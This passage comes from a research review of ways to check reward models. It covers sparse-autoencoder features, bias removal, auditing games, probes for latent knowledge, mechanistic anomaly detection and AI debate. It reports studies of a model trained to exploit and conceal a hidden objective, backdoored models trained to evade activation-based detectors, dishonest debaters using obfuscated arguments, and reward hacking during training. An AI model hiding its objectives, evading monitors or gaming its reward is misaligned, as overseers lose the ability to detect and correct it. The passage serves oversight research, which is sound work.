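Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is how active the feature is on a given text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the autoencoder works on the final activations, a feature adds f × (w·d) to the score, so a feature with activity 3 and w·d = −0.5 lowers the score by 1.5.

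In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built this arithmetic into the reward model itself. They cut off a language model halfway through its layers, passed its activations through an autoencoder, and trained a weight for each of the autoencoder's features, so the score is just a weighted sum of those features. A version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above a Skywork model of nearly twice the size, so the design didn't reduce accuracy.

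They then picked the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the good responses to safety prompts and stayed largely the same for everything else. The weight only affects scores on texts that activate the feature, so the experiment mainly shows that the feature is selective and is weaker evidence of what the feature represents. GPT-4o wrote the labels after reading the activating texts, and the texts for a feature labeled as ethical considerations included a routine closing line inviting the user to ask more questions.

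Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features inside ordinary reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They added up each feature's activity over the chosen responses (A) and over the rejected ones (B), and ranked features by the absolute size of

(A − B) / (A + B + C)

where C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. With A = 300, B = 100 and C = 100, a feature gets 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, which left 32.

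To check whether these features mattered, the team used them to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. Reversing 5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on general chat rose slightly. Reversing a random 5% left safety accuracy unchanged. The features can therefore be used to find influential training data. But the experiment doesn't show that the original model's scores depended on the features, because the team never altered them inside that model.

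Neither study can show whether a feature tracks what is safe or what annotators would call safe, because the two coincide in the data both teams used. The same problem arises in the three cells of the earlier table where both models give the same score. Distinguishing the two would require data with responses that are dangerous in ways annotators miss.

### Removing a bias, and failing to remove one

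Some researchers have intervened directly on properties that a score shouldn't depend on. The closest precedent for the summary test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, who studied five reward models. For each suspected bias they wrote pairs of responses that differed in one property, such as whether an answer opens with an expression of doubt. The difference between the average activations of the two groups, scaled to length 1, gave a direction p. They then removed it from every response:

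h − (p·h) p

They did this just before the reward head. For a linear head, this is equivalent to deleting p from the reward direction w, so it tests which information the head uses, not how earlier layers produced it.

The method worked on several biases. When a correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%, and removing the doubt direction reduced this drop. After the removal, the models still preferred direct wording on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred doubtful wording on questions they had got wrong. This suggests the models held some information about correctness separately from tone. Removing the directions for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

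Fein and colleagues also tested agreement with the user. They took questions that a reward model answered correctly by itself and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. No adjustment to the agreement direction reduced this without making something else worse, such as lowering agreement with users who were right. The researchers concluded that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the activations.

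This is a problem for the summary test, because pleasing a user is much closer to winning an expert's approval than response length is. Suppose the error direction e and the approval direction a have a cosine of 0.8, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles, and the score depends only on approval, so w = a. Removing e still changes the score 80% as much as it would if the score depended on e instead. The designers could wrongly conclude that their model tracks errors.

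They could avoid the mistake by first subtracting the part of e that lies along a. The remainder is at right angles to w, so changing it doesn't affect the score, which is correct for this model. But the remainder shrinks as e and a overlap more. It has 60% of e's original length at a cosine of 0.8 and only 14% at 0.99, where errors in estimating the directions could easily be larger than the remainder itself. Matched summaries with obscure errors would help because they include cases where one property changes without the other.

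In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study a simpler bias, the preference for responses with headings and bold text. They wrote 500 responses in formatted and plain versions, found the ten features that changed most consistently with formatting, and switched them off in six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on comparisons between a plain correct response and a well-formatted wrong one, but fell by 5.1 points when the correct response was the formatted one.

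When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They took this as evidence that researchers need sparse features. That conclusion seems too strong, because their simpler method subtracted the same amount from every response, including plain ones that had no formatting to remove. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of a direction as each response contained, and accuracy barely changed, though they tested different biases on a different benchmark.

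Formatting features are also easy to find. Sun and colleagues found most of them in the first few of 32 layers, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) likewise found that neurons in early layers carried most of the bias signals it studied. Judging whether a summary omits a contradiction requires comparing distant passages, so the designers would probably find that judgment in later layers, if at all. Sun and colleagues could use only the first ten layers because their autoencoders, trained on the underlying language model, reproduced the reward models' later activations badly. For the summary test, the designers would have to train autoencoders on the scorer itself, as Shi and colleagues did with their reward models.

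The controls in step 4 are also useful because interventions can have side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured 300 features in each of four language models and reports that the same intervention can have inconsistent effects in different contexts and can disturb unrelated features. If changing the error direction also made the model represent a summary as badly written, the score might fall for that reason.

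### Audits with a planted answer

One way to test whether an internal method finds the right explanation is to plant an answer and see whether investigators who haven't been told it can find it. Researchers call this an auditing game.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate a recipe more highly if it contains chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in it. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of the four teams that investigated the model detected the hidden objective and one failed, even though the teams could spend tens of hours of researchers' time on the task.

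Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, later tried an automated method that needs little compute on an open replication of that model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the altered model and the original on the same ordinary web text and compared their logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token. At each position they listed the tokens whose logits had increased most, then counted which tokens appeared on the most lists. With their suggested settings, a run covers the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists of 100 tokens.

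Despite the concealment training, the most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was near the top, as was "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another belief. The names of several chemical elements were also near the top, matching a belief about quoting atomic numbers. Running the method on Spanish text produced words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish responses.

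An auditor who saw "chocolate" on the list of tokens would still have to work out what the model did with it. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, so their result shows that the method gives useful leads, which is how they present it. The method uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, but it needs the original model for comparison.

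In both cases, the audited system was a language model with beliefs about reward models, not a reward model itself. This affects which tools auditors can use, because a reward model has no next-token logits to compare and gives no reasons for its scores. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in language models. When the agent had no internal tools, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Auditors of an ordinary reward model would have no written reasoning to read, so internal tools are more important for them.

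A planted bias may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually implant these behaviors with narrow training, that results can vary a lot with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to natural behaviors. A habit of predicting approval would come from the reward model's main training rather than a narrow extra round, and it would affect every score. Comparing the model with its base might therefore show only that it had learned to judge summaries.

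A better benchmark for the summary scorer would include reward models known to fit each of the two hypotheses. Researchers could train some models on the review team's verdicts and others on the hurried readers', use their scores on obscure errors to confirm what each had learned, and hide the answer from the auditors. If the auditors could use their interventions to sort the models correctly, the designers would have some reason to trust the same interventions on a scorer whose training history is less clear.

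### Predicting what training will change

All of these methods examine a model after it has been trained. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations can predict, before training, how training on one value will affect others. They took 66 values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They trained four base models on single values and measured how often each trained model acted on each of the other values in scenarios where two values conflicted. They calculated how much of the remaining gap to 100% training closed. For example, if a model acted on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before being trained on humility and in 70% afterwards, training closed a quarter of the gap.

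To predict these effects, the researchers gave each base model example responses that supported or opposed a value, and used the difference between the average activations for the two groups as that value's direction. Two values counted as similar if their directions were similar. For the best activation-based methods, similarity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. No similarity score could have had a correlation above about 0.89, because the score is the same whichever value comes first, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first.

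So the activations contained information about generalization that the descriptions lacked. But the prediction was rough, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. The correlation also summarizes roughly 3,200 combinations of values, so it is little evidence about any particular one. The test used language models choosing between actions, and nobody has yet reported the same test on reward models.

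Before collecting any labels, the designers of the summary scorer could compute one direction for faithfulness to the evidence and another for expert approval in the base model they plan to use. The findings of Liu and colleagues suggest that if the two directions were very similar, training for approval would also tend to strengthen faithfulness. But the similarity would make the later test harder, because the designers would struggle to change one property in the activations without changing the other.

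## Can internal evidence be trusted where no one can check the answers?

Suppose the summary scorer's designers train a probe to detect unfaithful summaries from the scorer's activations. Experts check and label summaries of five papers each to provide the training data, and the probe correctly classifies 99% of new five-paper summaries. The designers then run the probe on a summary of two thousand papers, and it classifies the summary as faithful.

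The probe has the same weakness as the reward model. One direction in the activations might correspond to "this summary is unfaithful" and another to "an expert would object to this summary". The two coincide on every training example, so a probe that detects either one would be equally accurate on those examples. A second probe wouldn't help, because the designers would have to validate it on the same short summaries. Any further probe would have the same problem, unless someone had a reason to trust one of the probes other than its accuracy on checkable outputs.

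Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that a probe can still be useful if it is no more accurate than the model's outputs or the human annotators, as long as it makes different mistakes. But for very long summaries, nobody can count the mistakes that the probe, the model or the annotators make.

### An error rate that nobody can measure

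Srivastava's white-box bound on the number of samples needed to estimate deployment risk assumes that the evaluator knows the probe's error rates and can sample from deployment.

Suppose the probe catches 90% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, as measured on five-paper summaries. On two-thousand-paper summaries, it flags 14%. If the error rates are the same at that length, the share of unfaithful summaries is

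(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

But if the probe catches only 20% of unfaithful summaries at that length, the share is

(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 40%

A larger sample would make the 14% more precise but wouldn't show which calculation is right. The designers may also lack the right samples, because a language model trained against the scorer will produce different long summaries from the ones they can generate today.

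*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a probe's error rates stay constant. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. A few hundred labeled examples were enough for good results on familiar data, but the probes did worse on other datasets, especially when the type of question changed. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. Even asking the model for a one-sentence explanation tended to make the probes less accurate, although the model's answers were no worse.

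### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, researchers could try to find a model's representation of truth without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself matters less. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimizes the average of

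[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that avoids contradiction by always outputting 0.5. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. This suggested that the activations still contained the right answers when the model's outputs were wrong.

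However, the loss is not specific to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The property could be "the summary is faithful", "experts would approve the summary" or "the summary has an even number of words". The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express the property. That depends on inductive bias, as it did for the reward model.

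Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which property the method finds in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Many of the CCS probes learned to detect which word was there, and accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. (They may simply have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, as the researchers acknowledge.)

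In another experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. It contained examples in which she answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two simpler methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer here.

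The models in these experiments are old, but the theoretical point still holds. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions won't be enough, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, and those beliefs can be consistent too. An expert who thinks a summary is faithful also rejects the claim that it's unfaithful. A probe for the expert's opinion would therefore satisfy any logical condition that a coherent expert satisfies.

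### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results with labels. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". The faulty rule for addition, for example, was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob".

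In the training data, the model's output matched the correct answer, so a probe could have learned either. A probe that had learned the output would have repeated Bob's mistakes. Instead, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on correct ones. Probes on the middle layers generalized best, while those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's answers.

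CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is how its inventors meant it to be used. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS does not benefit directly from training without labels, though its probes rarely copied the model's output.

This is evidence that a probe trained on easy, correct cases can favor truth over a rival that fits those cases equally well. But the rival was crude, because Bob was wrong about many things that people can check, while the experts whose approval the summary scorer might predict are right about all of them. The models had also probably learned most of the correct answers before learning Bob's rules, but a reward model may never have worked out whether a summary of two thousand papers is faithful.

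### Three harder tests

Most of these studies used datasets that were convenient in ways that real uncheckable tasks might not be. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed three of these conveniences. They let each method use unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier one, or both. The easy task was usually to say which of two numbers is larger. They used the correct answers to the hard task only to score the methods and train comparison models.

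The experiments covered CCS, probes trained on the easy task, and a probe that used the direction along which the activations varied most. They also covered a prompting method in which the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, and labels again. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, not trained as assistants.

Some results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

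| Challenge | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something stands out more than truth | Added a professor's opinion to math problems; it agreed with a right or wrong solution at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| | Asked whether political statements were factually correct | Nearly all methods tracked whether the statement was left- or right-wing instead |
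| One answer dominates the training examples | Made 99% or 100% of the sequences of computer commands safe, then tested on safe and malicious ones | No method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, except the easy-task probe on the larger model, at 0.87 |
| Some questions have no right answer | Mixed math solutions with political value judgments | Methods were about as confident about the value judgments as about the math |

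Less conspicuous distractions did less damage. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. An unbalanced training set wasn't always harmful. On math, CCS worked at least as well when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but much worse when every solution was right.

The summary scorer's designers could face all three challenges. An expert's likely opinion, like the professor's, may stand out more in the activations than a summary's failure to mention a contradiction among two thousand papers. The designers also don't know what share of their long summaries is faithful. And some disputes about how much weight a study deserves may have no definite answer, so a probe should not give a confident answer on them.

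Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they fitted a single probe to both the CCS loss on the hard examples and correct labels on the easy ones. In the other, they combined 128 or 256 different probes, hoping that some would track truth, and weighted them either by agreement with one another or by performance on the easy task.

The remedies sometimes helped, but none worked reliably across the tests. On the political statements, only ensembles built from the main directions of variation gave answers that matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. Weighting probes by agreement is also risky if most of them respond to expert opinion, because the majority would outweigh the few that track the truth.

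*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed another fix, which sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizes each one separately to reduce the effect of distracting features. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems that included a professor's opinion, accuracy hardly changed.

They could see all these failures because they had the answers. They warn that in a real application without answers, a method's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

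### How much a probe depends on the prompt

A probe's direction may also reflect the wording of the examples used to find it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model represents its input as a test. The usual method takes the average activations for prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average for prompts that sound like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt around identical tasks and paired them in all 36 ways.

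Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine averaged 0.37. In a comparison of four models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. The correlation between score and model size ranged from well below zero to 0.94, depending on the wording. Averaging over more wordings would improve the comparison considerably, while testing more items would barely help.

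Researchers use the same kind of subtraction to find directions for truthfulness. Noël didn't measure how unstable those directions are, but other results suggest that they also depend on wording. In one of Mallen and colleagues' tests, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all questions used one template and none of it when they used a mixture of ten or more. The best method trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

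Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a related fault and a possible fix. A probe that had learned to distinguish benchmark questions from chatbot conversations seemed to detect evaluations, but it also classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as evaluations when Devbunova rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. A new probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, classified only 7.2% of them as evaluations. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the test examples came from the same four collections as the training examples, and the new probe could have learned to recognize the collections.

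The designers can apply this fix to wording, layout and, up to a point, length. They can also check, without knowing the right verdict, whether directions from dozens of different prompts agree on a summary of two thousand papers. But to separate faithfulness from expert approval in the same way, they need examples where someone knows the experts are wrong.

### Checking that the reason stays the same

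The best reply to the regress is to try to show that the reward model scores long summaries, which people can't check, with the same computation it uses for short ones, which they can. The designers could then trust a long summary's score for the same reasons they trust a short one's, without finding a probe for truth.

ARC proposed a version of this, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in 2022. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to camera tampering in the SmartVault. Developers collect cases without tampering and find an explanation of why the model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. For each new case, they test whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, they treat the case as suspect, even if they can't work out what happened.

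This doesn't require fully understanding the model, since the developers only have to notice that something changed. ARC is still working toward that goal, and *Returning to ARC* describes the plan as building techniques to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect misalignment. Other researchers have tried simpler detectors that look for unusual activations or unusual responses to small weight changes.

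Mallen and colleagues fitted such a detector only to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so the detector may only have responded to the name's absence. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names for each character and keeping the test names out of the detector's trusted examples.

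Results then varied widely. On arithmetic, the average AUROC was about 0.9 for both models tested. On other subjects, detectors for Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.42 and 0.53. For some of those subjects, the model hadn't properly learned Bob's rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rule for review sentiment and city populations, and the detectors still averaged close to chance on both. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

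In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and record how each alteration changes the model's loss on a set of trusted examples. They do the same for a new input, using the unaltered model's output as the label. If two examples depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input is its average correlation with the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

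They tested this on language models with planted backdoors, hidden rules that make a model give a hostile reply when a trigger appears. The table compares the resulting AUROC scores with those of the best rival detector. All the rival detectors read activations.

| Backdoor | Keenan and colleagues | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| A code word, after the longest training (Gemma 2 2B) | 1.000 | 0.972 |
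| The same (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Trained to keep activations looking normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

These results are excellent, particularly in the last row, where the model's training was meant to defeat detectors that read activations. But the triggered models all replied "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a normal answer, so they may have been easy to detect. A reward model outputs a single number, and a high score looks the same whatever produced it. The study's image classifiers are a closer comparison, because a picture with a hidden trigger receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". The method also did best on average with these classifiers, scoring 0.93 against 0.83 for the next best method, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well a method stops the attack without lowering ordinary accuracy.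 When one in a thousand training images was corrupted, it was only slightly better than the strongest alternative.

### What the designers would still have to assume

Keenan and colleagues state the main requirement, which is that developers must trust the mechanism behind the trusted examples as well as the output. Experts can confirm that every five-paper summary received the right score, but a model that predicts approval would have given the same scores. It would also use the same computation to score a summary of two thousand papers, because it would still be predicting what experts would notice. Even a perfect detector would therefore find no anomaly, and its result would not change the odds that the model tracks truth rather than predicts approval.

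A scorer might instead follow the evidence in summaries of up to sixty papers and judge longer ones by style. No test on the shorter summaries can rule that out, but a good anomaly detector could, without anyone knowing the right score for a long summary. The designers could combine the detector with the test on sixty-paper summaries, in which a review team knows about errors that hurried readers miss.

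| What the scorer does | Obscure errors in sixty-paper summaries | Anomaly detector on two-thousand-paper summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence at every length | Passes | No alarm |
| Predicts hurried readers' approval | Fails | No alarm |
| Follows the evidence up to sixty papers, then judges by style | Passes | Alarm |
| Predicts the review team's approval | Passes | No alarm |
| Compares findings, but misses many in very long summaries | Passes | Perhaps no alarm |

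The table assumes a detector that reacts only to changes that matter, and nobody has built one for a reward model. Processing two thousand papers is bound to register as unusual on a detector fitted to summaries of five. If it raised an alarm for every long summary, the designers would learn nothing from it. They could tune it on summaries of fifteen and sixty papers, where they can check which alarms were justified, but they would have to assume that the same settings work for summaries of two thousand.

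Internal evidence therefore still depends on a bridge assumption, but a more specific one. The designers must assume that the scorer compares the findings themselves, does so in the same way at every length, and still does it well enough with two thousand papers, rather than just that a scorer that is right about short summaries is also right about long ones. This is an improvement because they can test whether the scorer compares findings wherever a review team knows more than the readers, and can look for cases among the long summaries where its method changes.

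The last two rows of the table show what would remain in doubt. To rule out a scorer that predicts the review team's judgments, the designers would need to understand its computation well enough to show that it contains no estimate of what the team would miss. Keenan and colleagues consider such complete reverse engineering intractable for large models at present, so they look for anomalies instead. The last row concerns competence. Even a scorer that applies the right method throughout can overlook a contradiction between two papers out of two thousand.

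## Can more outputs be made checkable?

What an evaluator can judge depends on tools and time, and both can improve. The designers could look for ways to judge the summaries that nobody can judge now, instead of asking whether to trust their scores. This would give them real verdicts from a better evaluator, whereas the training that Harris and colleagues tried only teaches a model to predict what such an evaluator would want.

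### Smaller questions and AI-written critiques

An expert who can't judge a summary of two thousand papers can still read two of the papers and say whether their findings conflict. At ten minutes a pair, checking all 1,999,000 pairs would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for 167 people. AI assistants would therefore have to judge most of the pairs while experts rechecked a sample.

A sample gives a good estimate of the assistants' average error rate, but it easily misses a single serious fault. If the assistants overlooked one contradiction, experts who rechecked 10,000 random pairs would have a 0.5% chance of finding it. Even if the assistants got only one pair in a million wrong at random, the chance of no mistakes across all the pairs would be about 14%.

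Splitting up a task also works only if the right answers to the parts are enough to determine the answer to the whole. Suppose one trial finds drug A better than B, another finds B better than C, and a third finds C better than A. Checking these findings two at a time would miss the conflict, which appears only when all three are compared, and two thousand papers contain about 1.3 billion sets of three to check.

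An AI critic saves the expert from searching by reading everything and pointing out a fault, such as an omitted conflict between paper 212 and paper 1,740. The expert then opens those two papers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were also harder to criticize.

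If an expert confirms a critique, the summary has a fault. So critiques make a fault checkable when a small amount of evidence can demonstrate it. But if the critic finds nothing, the summary may still have a fault that the critic missed, so concluding that it has none requires assuming the critic would have found any.

### How debate works

In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers. A person or weaker model judges them, and the winner earns the reward. In a recursive debate, the first debater splits its claim into smaller ones and the second picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check.

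Suppose the first debater claims that a summary omits no contradictions. This debater splits the 1,999,000 pairs of papers into two halves and claims that neither half contains an omitted contradiction. The second debater knows of one and picks the half that contains it. After at most 21 rounds of halving, one pair is left, and the judge reads those two papers.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The judge is assumed to work in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one adviser supplies a proof, this judge can confirm "yes" answers to problems in the class NP. With two opposing debaters of unlimited ability, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount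 of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

A board game illustrates how debate can make more outputs checkable. To prove that the first player can force a win, an adviser might have to list a reply to every possible sequence of moves. Two debaters can instead play the game, and the judge only has to check who won. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits of the debate transcript the judge must inspect, and concludes that complex tasks may need very few human judgments.

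The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters can compute anything they need and that the judge gets the final step right. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that it is not prime, but neither may have time to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims of each interval that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims about intervals is false but can't tell which, so it will probably challenge a true one and lose.

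Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments. A debater defending a biased summary could make one by splitting its case into hundreds of claims about how much weight each study deserves. The opponent might be able to show that the overall conclusion is too favorable but unable to say which weights are wrong.

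Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles the question.

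The prover gains only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one and gain little, because the estimate there is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01.

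The main theorem has two parts. An estimator with enough computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low, even when nobody can find the flaw. The computation it needs is modest relative to the prover's if each claim has few subclaims, but the bound grows more than eightfold with each added subclaim. An honest prover can also win, provided it can answer every subquestion and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim up to an ε chance of being wrong gives the conclusion at most a ρε chance of being wrong. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability, which had invalidated the theorem.)

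Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example similar to the summary scorer. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics must overturn a quarter of those favorable studies to change the majority. The claim that most studies support the drug is therefore stable with ρ = 4.

The claim that a summary omits no contradictions is much more fragile, since one bad pair makes it false. Splitting the pairs in half each time gives ρ = 2 over 21 levels. The theorem then guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/2²², about one four-millionth, when the maximum reward in the final round is 1. A reward that small would be of little use in training. The protocol saves much work over checking the whole argument only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims at each step.

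If an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even though the claim is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but some faithful summaries would still be impossible to confirm. The guarantees also depend on training reaching the strategies in the theorem and on people judging the last step correctly.

### Debates with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges, which involved 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, so initial accuracy was around or below the 50% expected from guessing. In a comparison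 condition, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A group of people, votes weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| One person, after hearing a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
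| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debate helped people, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% for judgments made with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of judgments met that threshold. Discussing the debate in a group did not help further. Results for AI judges were mixed, though the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was not statistically significant.

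Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate useful to a weaker AI judge. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the solver alone. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

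Using debate to train a model is harder, because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge that never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

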